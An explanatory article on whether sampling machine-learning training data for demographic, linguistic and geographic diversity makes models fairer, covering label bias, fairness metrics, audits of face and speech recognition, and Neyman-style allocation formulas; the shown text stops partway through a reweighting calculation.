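# Sampling training data for demographic, linguistic and geographic diversity: does it make machine learning fairer?

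## What it means to sample training data for diversity

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Sampling training data for diversity means deliberately choosing those examples to cover the people, languages and places the system will serve. Developers do this because such systems often make more errors for groups that are rare in their data. A group here is any set of people or examples that share a recorded attribute, such as sex, region or language. Whether diverse sampling makes a system fairer depends on what caused the errors and on what "fairer" means.

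The examples a system learns from are its training set. Each example usually pairs an input with a label, the answer the system should give. A photograph of a skin lesion might be labelled "malignant", and a recording might be labelled with its transcript. Some labels come from annotators, people who assign labels or ratings, and others come from existing records, such as a hospital's diagnoses. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce its average error over all the examples, and the result is a model. A group that supplies one example in a hundred therefore has only about a hundredth of the weight in that average.

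Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training, because the model may have memorised the examples it was trained on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe how developers usually split a single collection of data into the training and test sets. A group that is missing from the training set is then likely to be missing from the test set too, in which case nobody measures the model's errors on that group.

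### How collection leaves groups out

Much training data comes from web scraping, the automatic copying of public pages, images and recordings. Scraping reaches only what people have put online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people do not use the internet. In high-income countries 93% of people use it, compared with 32% in low-income countries, and use is higher in cities (82%) than in the countryside (63%). People who are online also differ in how much they publish and in which language. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages underlies many training sets for language models, began a project in December 2024 to address its surplus of English, and invited speakers of other languages to contribute. The size of that surplus depends on whether one counts websites or web pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content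 languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages.

The other common method is convenience sampling, which means taking whoever is easiest to reach. Suresh and Guttag note that data from a smartphone app will underrepresent older and poorer people, and that scans for a disease may exist only for patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to refer. Their best-known example is ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images that became standard for training image recognition systems. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Reusing data makes the problem worse, because the original reasons for including or omitting people have nothing to do with the new use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) observe in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning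 and AI Systems* that developers often train on data gathered for a different purpose.

Representation bias occurs when training data has too few examples, or none, from some part of the population that a system will serve. It can occur even when the sample accurately reflects that population. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random sample will be about 5% minority, but a model trained on it may still be less reliable for that minority. The absolute number of examples matters as well as the share, since 5% of a thousand examples is 50 and 5% of a million is 50,000.

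Label bias, in which the recorded answers are systematically wrong for one group, is a different problem, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on people's ratings of past candidates, and it rates women lower. He collects many more examples of women, but the program still rates them lower because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

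Deleting the column that records race or sex does not necessarily stop a model from discriminating by it, because other features can stand in for it. A first name or a browsing history, for example, can indicate sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give this explanation in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and call such features redundant encodings.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much each fault matters. They introduced faults in controlled ways into the training data of seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the true positive rate, which is how often the model answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". In most of the datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the gap in this rate between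 the two groups. The largest effect was in a dataset on income, where removing all the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Labelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners caused the same increase, and mislabelling all of them raised the gap to 0.55. Wrong labels also widened the gap more in datasets where the other features predicted group membership well, presumably because the model could then apply the wrong answers to that group alone.

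That seriously challenges the idea that missing data is the main problem, though it probably applies best where the same relationship holds for every group. If income depends on education and hours worked in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn to predict women's income from data on men. A speech recognition model, however, cannot learn an unfamiliar accent from recordings of people with other accents.

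### Averages, gaps and worst groups

Suppose that a system gives one answer to each of 1,000 people. It is right for 95% of a group of 900 and for 70% of the other 100. That makes 855 + 70 = 925 correct answers, an overall accuracy of 92.5%. This figure does not show that accuracy is 25 percentage points lower for the smaller group, which is a tenth of the population but gets 30 of the 75 wrong answers.

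Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the general rule as a weighted sum:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the population × group error)

Group error is the model's average error on test examples from one group only. In the example, the total error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Cutting the small group's error by ten points would lower the total by one point, and so would cutting the large group's error by 1.1 points. A developer who looks only at the total therefore has no reason to prefer cutting the small group's error.

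Real gaps can be much wider. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and sorted the pictures into four groups by hair colour and sex. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The model was right on 94.8% of test pictures overall, but on only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. It scored at least 99.9% in every group on the training pictures, so the failure showed up only when test results were separated by group.

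One measure of fairness is the gap, the difference in error or accuracy between two groups (25 points in the example above). Another is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest (70%). For speech recognition, the usual error measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says twenty words and the transcript has two wrong, one missing and one added, the rate is 4/20, or 20%. Because added words count, the rate for a very bad transcript can exceed 100%.

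For yes-or-no decisions, overall accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare, because a missed cancer and a false alarm do not cost the same. Hardt and colleagues proposed requiring equal true positive rates, a condition they named equal opportunity. Write Y = 1 for a person whose correct answer is "yes", Ŷ = 1 for a "yes" from the model, and A for the group. The condition is then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

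In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires this for people who would not repay. Both conditions assume that the labels, Y, are correct. If the labels are biased against a group, a model can meet these conditions and still treat that group's members unfairly.

A gap can also shrink because results get worse for the better-served group. If accuracy for the 900 people falls from 95% to 80% and accuracy for the 100 falls from 70% to 68%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 12, even though accuracy has fallen for both groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and describe how it could happen in cancer screening. A hospital finds that its software misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white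 ones. It first moves borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to some needless scans. It then moves borderline white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which narrows the gap further without helping any Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern of gains for one group and losses for the other when they ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits. A report that gives only the difference between groups cannot show this pattern.

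Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured a case of levelling down in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. On a set of skin-lesion images, a training method that penalises differences between younger and older patients cut the gap between them from 4.11 to 3.07 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. But the worse-served group's score also fell, from 84.67 to 82.57, and the better-served group lost about three points. Tan, Hu and Zhang therefore propose a no-harm test, which requires that a fairer model not have a higher error than the ordinary one for any group. Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta built, as a legal settlement required, to even out who sees advertisements for opportunities such as housing.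 The evaluation found that the system improved the agreed metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

### A sampling plan, step by step

Deliberate sampling is much older than machine learning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe a survey that the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer presented in the 1890s. Kiaer's team used the census to decide how many people to count in each county and picked districts to reflect the main industries. They told the enumerators to visit rich and poor houses as well as middling ones, and later gathered more data where occupations did not match. A training set can be planned in a similar way, for example for a hypothetical speech recogniser in a country with three regions.

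1. Name the population to be served. This is everyone who will speak to the system, which may be quite different from the people in whatever recordings already exist.

2. Choose the attributes. Region, sex and four age bands give 24 combinations, so 1,000 speakers yield about 42 for each. Add five first languages and the figure drops to eight. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an effort to balance the people shown in ImageNet that could handle only one attribute at a time for this reason. Each attribute also needs a demographic label, a recorded value such as age or skin tone, and those records can be unreliable.

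3. Set quotas, meaning a number of speakers or hours for each combination.

4. Recruit speakers, or search existing archives for them. A quota fixes how many people come from a group without fixing which ones, and a recruiter who fills the rural quota from one agricultural college has met it. The make-up of a group matters: *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lost worst-group accuracy on a bird-recognition task when the mix of species inside the rare group changed between training and testing.

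5. Label the recordings, with annotators who understand each region's speech. Careless labels can undo the work. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, leaving that group out of training entirely gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although several of the differences were within the noise.

6. Check the counts after cleaning. If noisy recordings come mostly from one region, discarding them will empty that region's quota, and someone has to go back for more.

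7. Test by group, on enough people to tell. An accuracy of 70% measured on 100 people carries a margin of about nine points either way, so a small group may need far more than its natural share of the test set.

The third step hides a choice about what the quotas are for. With 1,000 hours of recording to distribute, the three regions might receive:

| Target | North (70% of people) | Coast (25%) | Islands (5%) |
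|---|---|---|---|
| Population proportions | 700 hours | 250 hours | 50 hours |
| Equal shares | 333 hours | 333 hours | 333 hours |
| Extra weight for the worst-served | 300 hours | 200 hours | 500 hours |

Population proportions produce what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call a miniature, a small copy of the whole. Equal shares come closer to what they call coverage, where every relevant part of the population appears but not necessarily in proportion. The last row applies if a trial version of the recogniser did worst on the islands, so nobody can draw up that sample until someone has tested by group. People use the word "representative" for more than one of these. According to Chasalow and Levy, survey statisticians have accepted lopsided samples since Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934, provided that they know each person's chance of selection and can correct for it afterwards. There is a separate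 mathematical literature on which group shares (the fraction of training examples from each group) give the lowest error.

Developers have three main tools for changing each group's share of the training data. One is balancing, which gives every group the same share. With a fixed collection, that means discarding examples from the large groups or repeating examples from the small ones.

Reweighting leaves the collection as it is and makes some examples count for more in training. In Rolf and colleagues' version, an example's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training set. If a group is 20% of the population and 5% of the data, each of its examples counts four times. Errors are multiplied too, so one mislabelled recording has the effect of four. If the group has very few examples, the result can vary widely depending on which people happened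 to be sampled.

Targeted collection means gathering new examples from chosen groups or places. It can supply accents, faces or street scenes missing from the existing data, and developers can adjust it as they go, for instance by always collecting next from the group for which the model is least accurate. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the three methods. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting from specific groups can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent.

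## Audits of datasets and deployed systems

Before paying for targeted data collection, a developer needs to know which groups the existing data misses and which get most of the errors. Some auditors count what is in a dataset, while others test a finished product on examples from each group. They can seldom do both for the same product, because companies rarely publish their training data.

### Where the pictures come from

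In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google published *No Classification without Representation*, an early count of where dataset images came from and the source of the ImageNet figures given earlier. They also examined Open Images, a larger Google collection. Almost a third of its pictures came from the United States, and about 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. A model trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan, presumably because wedding clothes differ.

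Models that connect pictures with text now learn from far larger collections of captioned images, most of which have no reliable record of where they were taken. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) inferred locations from the captions instead. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags, and drew up to a million captions mentioning each one from each of three English-language datasets (Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions). A language model picked out any place name in a caption, retrieved similar names from a geographical database and then assigned a country. The rest of the caption helps with ambiguous names such as Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. A second program discarded pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the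 method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48% of the pictures that the method could place. African countries supplied 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. In Re-LAION, countries' shares correlated more strongly with the size of their economies (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the number of people online (0.34). South America's share was 26.4% among Re-LAION's Spanish captions, so its low share in the English data is partly a result of looking only at English captions.

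These shares are uncertain because 55% to 58% of the captions in each dataset mention no place. In Re-LAION, 20% of captions for flags and 83% of captions for kitchens mention none. People probably name a country more often when they are describing somewhere foreign to their readers. Captions for American kitchens on American websites may therefore omit the location, which would make the true American share higher than the measured one.

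Counting pictures by country also doesn't show how varied they are. Norway has more pictures than Mexico in Re-LAION, but they are less diverse, and many of them show mountains, scenery and bridges. A collector using national quotas would consider Norway well covered. Basu and colleagues also generated pictures of each thing in each country with Stable Diffusion 1.3, an image generator trained on the English part of LAION. The generated pictures looked fairly realistic but had almost none of the variety of the real photographs. This was true across continents, including those with many training pictures, so a shortage of training pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

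### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known audit of deployed systems is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Two existing sets of test faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80% and 86%), so they built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the portraits by sex and by skin type, which they judged by eye. The smallest of the four groups, darker-skinned women, had about 270 people.

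Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

| Program | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
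| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |

In 2017 all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, although their overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%. Neither skin color nor sex alone accounts for the pattern. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, yet it got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong. The European and African parliaments used different photographers and cameras, which could have affected the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits separately and found the same disparity.

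By 2018, Microsoft's program misclassified about four of the darker-skinned women, down from about 56. The error for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1% in all three programs and total error also fell, so the smaller gap between groups did not come from worse results for lighter-skinned men.

Better training data may well explain the improvement, but Microsoft and IBM each changed the data and the model together, and neither published a version with only one of the changes. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun new collection with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. IBM said its new version used different training data and different recognition methods. The test portraits were also available to both companies by then, so they could have tuned their programs to that kind of picture.

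The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public exposure prompted the companies to act, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point.

### Official tests of face recognition

Telling men from women is a different task from face recognition, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. Police use face recognition to look for suspects, so a false match can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. It also attributes such cases to poor photographs and careless police work.

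The main official figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests programs that companies submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets out the method. A program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the pair counts as a match if the score passes a threshold. NIST sets the threshold so that the program wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then measures the false match rate within each of 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Both people in a pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than pairing people at random.

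In 2019 NIST reported that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Such differences remained in the March 2025 results, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists. The top-performing program wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Averaged over the ten best programs, the false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The rate of missed matches, where a program fails to connect two pictures of the same person, varied much less.

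The most extreme of these ratios deserve some caution. Small groups give noisy rates, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds noise. Cameras and lighting differ between countries. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name can also register as a false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that the racial difference his company finds in practice is a factor of about 1.5. I would give this less weight than NIST's measurements because it is a private remark from someone with a commercial interest, but the size of the difference in everyday use seems to be an open question.

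British tests come closer to actual police use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec program that searches the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.8, a search for someone who was not in the database returned a candidate in 0.04% of cases for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. There were only about 3,900 such searches, so the figure for white people represents one or two errors at most. The difference between the groups is clear, but the ratio between their rates is too uncertain to quote as a precise number.

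Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false candidates for everyone, but it also made the program miss more people who were in the database. With no threshold, the right person came up first in 99.9% of searches. At 0.9 the success rate was 91.9%, and it varied by ethnicity, at 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black volunteers. An auditor who reported only false candidates at 0.9 would have missed these differences.

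Among the volunteers, people aged 42 and over had the fewest false candidates (0.1%, against 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29), whereas NIST found that the oldest people fared worst. A likely reason is that half of the custody pictures show people between 22 and 40, so a young face has more lookalikes. If so, the gap comes partly from the database being searched and would remain even with perfect training data.

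Newer programs seem to do better, at least at some settings. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Idemia program, which it chose for a new national service, states that some settings are accurate and show no significant demographic variation.

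An audit can find "no significant variation" between groups because there were very few errors to compare. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a program that scans passers-by. Even with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, only three volunteers set off a false alert at a threshold of 55, too few to reveal a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, the differences by sex and ethnicity were statistically significant. Rare false alerts are good for passers-by, but they do not establish that the program works equally well on faces from every group.

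### Speech recognisers and the recording problem

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the standard audit of speech recognition. The researchers tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short extracts for each race, matched on the speaker's age and sex and on the length of the extract. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers) and Apple's the least (0.45 and 0.23), but all five had nearly double the error rate for Black speakers. The average rate was highest for Black men, at 0.41. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered unusable, made up 23% of those for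 Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the disparity. Missing vocabulary did not explain it, since 98% to 99% of the words spoken by either race appeared somewhere in each system's transcripts. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. They could not inspect the companies' own language models, which predict the next word, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. Finally, they compared error rates on 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. The rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers, at 0.13 against 0.07 for Microsoft and 0.28 against 0.12 for Apple.

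"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" (2020) concluded that the systems had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the training data included too little of their speech. The tests support the first conclusion fairly well, but the cause is a guess, since the companies had not released their training data.

The comparison is also difficult because all the Black speakers came from one archive and all the white speakers from another. The interviews with Black speakers came from Washington, Rochester in New York State and the small town of Princeville in North Carolina, while those with white speakers were recorded in California. Comparing identical phrases controls for the words spoken, but not for differences in microphones and rooms between the archives. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged the regional difference. They also mentioned that the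 Princeville interviews were on cassette tape, but thought this unlikely to affect their main results.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested whether recording quality affected the results. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on the archive of Black speakers. Its word error rate was 56% for Princeville but only 25% to 27% for two sites in Georgia, which is also in the South. On 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary film with professional sound, the rate was 29%. They argue that recording quality is therefore a confounder, meaning that it differs between the sites and affects the error rate by itself.

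I find this persuasive for Princeville, with some reservations. The film is a small sample, and people may speak more carefully for a film crew. Princeville's speech was also unusual, since language models trained on the other sites mostly predicted it poorly. More importantly, Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so they did not measure the racial gap again. In the original audit, the Washington interviews were digital recordings from 2016, so cassette tape cannot explain why their median error rate was 0.31, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 at the two Californian sites. By contrast, Rochester's rate was only 0.20, and its speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, the dialect that the archive set out to document. Dialect and recording probably both contribute to the 16-point gap, but nobody can tell from these data how much each contributes.

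More recent audits avoid some of these problems. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, who read word lists under the same recording conditions. Average error rates across four commercial systems were 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers is much smaller than in 2020, but word lists read aloud are easier to transcribe than conversation and leave less room for dialect. Each group had only four speakers, and the systems were from 2022.

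Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings from Fair-Speech, in which Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same sentences. All the recordings come from one collection, so differences between archives can't explain the gaps between groups, though speakers' phones and rooms may still differ. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was statistically clear in every model except the largest version of Whisper, where the error rates were 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers.

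Their results also show that which model looks fairest depends on the measure. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model, 8.5%, but that was three times its 2.8% rate for white speakers. An older model, Wav2Vec2, had the smallest ratio between the error rates of its worst- and best-served groups, 1.58, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. A Black user would therefore be much better off with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, despite its larger relative gap.

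Speech recognition errors can be far more frequent in hospitals and home care. Zolnoori and colleagues, in *Decoding disparities* (2024), tested four systems on conversations between patients and visiting nurses. The best of them, a general Amazon service, had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the 2026 review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Its error rate was 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than eleven, largely because it assigned words to the wrong speaker. If one group of patients tended to give shorter answers, that alone would raise that group's error rate.

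### From a gap to its cause

A well-run audit can show that a product makes more errors for one group than for another, on a particular test and at a particular setting. The evidence of such gaps is strong for speech recognition and face matching. It is much harder to infer from a gap that the group with more errors was rare in the training data.

The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western face recognition programs were more accurate on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces. Local training data is the obvious explanation, although the developers presumably also tested and adjusted their programs on local faces. NIST says only that under-representation in training data "can" produce differences in false matches. It attributes many missed matches to photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall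 or short person. More training data might help a program handle bad photographs, but better lighting could cost less.

Ginjala and colleagues found a gap that seems to have a different kind of cause. On English with an Indian accent, the small, medium and largest versions of Whisper had error rates of 17.6%, 13.2% and 19.0%. The largest version got fewer words wrong than the others but added many that nobody had said, sometimes repeating a phrase over and over. These additions made up half its errors. The five models built around a large language model added far fewer words on the same recordings. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the additions to Whisper's decoder, which writes out the words, but the models also differ in their training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

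Adding examples from a group that was rare in the training data may not help much if the recordings are poor, the labels are wrong or the model is unsuited to the task. An outside auditor sees only the finished product, so they cannot test whether the new examples would help. That test requires retraining the model on different data while keeping everything else the same.

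## What statistical theory says about how much to sample from each group

Developers retraining a model on new data must decide how many examples to take from each group. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem long before machine learning. In stratified sampling, they divide a population into groups, sample each one separately, and weight the results by group size. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the groups so that the combined estimate is as precise as possible. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) credit this paper with turning sampling theory into practical plans for large surveys.

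Neyman's rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary within the group. Suppose 10% of a country's people live on islands, where the standard deviation of income is three times that on the mainland. The products are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the islands and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the mainland, so the islands should get a quarter of the interviews. If incomes varied equally in both places, the islands would get only 10%. According to *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office (GUS), each group's product should also be divided by the square root of the cost of one interview in that group. If an island interview costs four times as much as a mainland one, the islands' share drops from 25% to about 14%.

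A survey of this kind produces one number for the whole country, whereas a machine-learning model has to work for each person. A mistake about island incomes has little effect on the national average because islanders are only a tenth of the population, but a speech recogniser that can't transcribe islanders' speech is no use to any of them. The best shares for training a model therefore differ from Neyman's, usually by giving more to small groups.

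### A formula for group error

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the training data:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term is the part of the error that only examples from the group can reduce. The number of those examples is n_g, and σ_g² measures how hard the group is to learn from its own data. The exponent p sets how quickly the term shrinks as n_g grows. Halving the term takes twice as many examples if p = 1 and four times as many if p = 0.5.

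Examples from any group can reduce the second term, so it depends on n, the size of the whole training set. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

The size of each term depends on the task. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, data from other groups doesn't help, and the second term is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, the first term is zero, and it doesn't matter which groups the examples come from.

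In most tasks, data from other groups probably helps a model predict for a given group, but less than the group's own data does. For example, a model might predict pay from years of experience, where each year adds the same amount for everyone but starting pay differs between two groups. Any worker's record helps to estimate the value of a year, but only records from a worker's own group help to estimate that group's starting pay. For a simple linear model of this kind, Rolf and colleagues prove that the error for a group has one part proportional to 1/n_g and another proportional to 1/n, where n_g is the number of records from that group and n is the total.

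The first term may have been small in the datasets where Ceccon and colleagues removed a disadvantaged group and the gap barely changed. But the formula is only an approximation, and it fails when a group has almost no examples. On real datasets it captures the general trends, though the estimated values are uncertain.

### The shares that minimise average error

Write γ_g for a group's share of the population and α_g for its share of the training set, so that n_g = α_g × n. The average error over the population is the sum of each group's error multiplied by γ_g. If the total number of examples is fixed, the second and third terms of the formula are the same whatever the shares. The developer therefore only has to minimise

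Σ γ_g × σ_g² × α_g^(−p)

with shares that add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a few examples from one group to another cannot lower the average, so an extra example must be worth the same in every group. Taking the derivative, this means that

p × γ_g × σ_g² × α_g^(−(p+1))

has the same value for all groups. Solving for α_g gives Rolf and colleagues' result:

α_g is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

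The total n does not appear in this formula, so the best shares are the same for a thousand examples as for a million. With p = 1, the exponent is one half, a square root. If a minority is 10% of the population and both groups are equally hard, the square roots are 0.316 for the minority and 0.949 for the majority, so the minority should get 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, its square root doubles to 0.632 and its share rises to 40%.

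A developer might instead want both groups to have the same error. If the second and third terms are zero and p = 1, each group's error is σ_g²/n_g, so each group's share of the data must be proportional to its σ_g². Whatever its share of the population, the minority then needs 50% of the data if both groups have the same σ², and 80% if its σ² is four times as large as the majority's.

The table works these cases out for 1,000 training examples, with σ² = 10 for the majority.

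| Minority's σ² | Minority's share of the data | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% (as in the population) | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 25% (lowest average) | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 50% (equal errors) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 10% (as in the population) | 40.0% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 40% (lowest average) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 50% (balanced) | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
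| 40 | 80% (equal errors) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Sampling in proportion to the population is a poor choice in both cases, even for someone who cares only about average error. It gives the same average error as equalising the groups' errors, for any number of groups, when p = 1 and the other terms are zero. When the minority is harder, equalising cuts its error from 40% to 5% but raises the majority's from 1.1% to 5%. In that case, giving each group half the data yields an average error of 2.6%, close to the 2.5% achieved by the shares that minimise it.

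Developers seldom know σ² before they collect data, but a rough estimate may be enough. When the groups are equally hard, any minority share from 20% to 33% keeps the average error within about 3% of its minimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article published by Statistics Canada, proves a similar result for surveys: there is a flat region around the best compromise between proportional sampling and Neyman's rule. The minority's own error, however, falls from 5% to 3% as its share rises from 20% to 33%, so a developer can often help the minority a good deal with little effect on the average error.

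The exponent matters more. With p = 0.5, the best share for an equally hard 10% minority is 19% rather than 25%, because extra examples help less. Equalising the errors also takes a much larger share for a harder minority, which would need 94% of the data if its σ² were four times the majority's.

Rolf and colleagues prove that when there are more than two groups and all are equally hard to learn, any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share of the training data. Groups of above-average size can also get more than their population share. For example, if four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, their best shares of the training data with p = 1 are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

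If δ_g differs between groups, sampling may not be able to equalise errors without doing harm. Suppose the minority's error cannot go below 8% because its recordings are noisy, while the majority's could fall to 1%. Sampling could then equalise the two only by levelling down, which means giving the majority so little data that its error rises to at least 8%.

### Why reweighting is a weaker substitute

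Reweighting leaves n_g the same, so it gives the model no more information about the group. If the model already gets nearly every training example right, as Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour model did, the weights may also have little effect, because an error close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by four.

Large weights also make the result less stable. Suppose that a training set has 500 people, of whom five are from a minority, and the developer wants both groups to count equally. Each minority member then gets 10% of the total weight, and each of the other 495 people gets about 0.1%. The variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which here is

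5 × 0.1² + 495 × (0.5/495)² ≈ 0.0505

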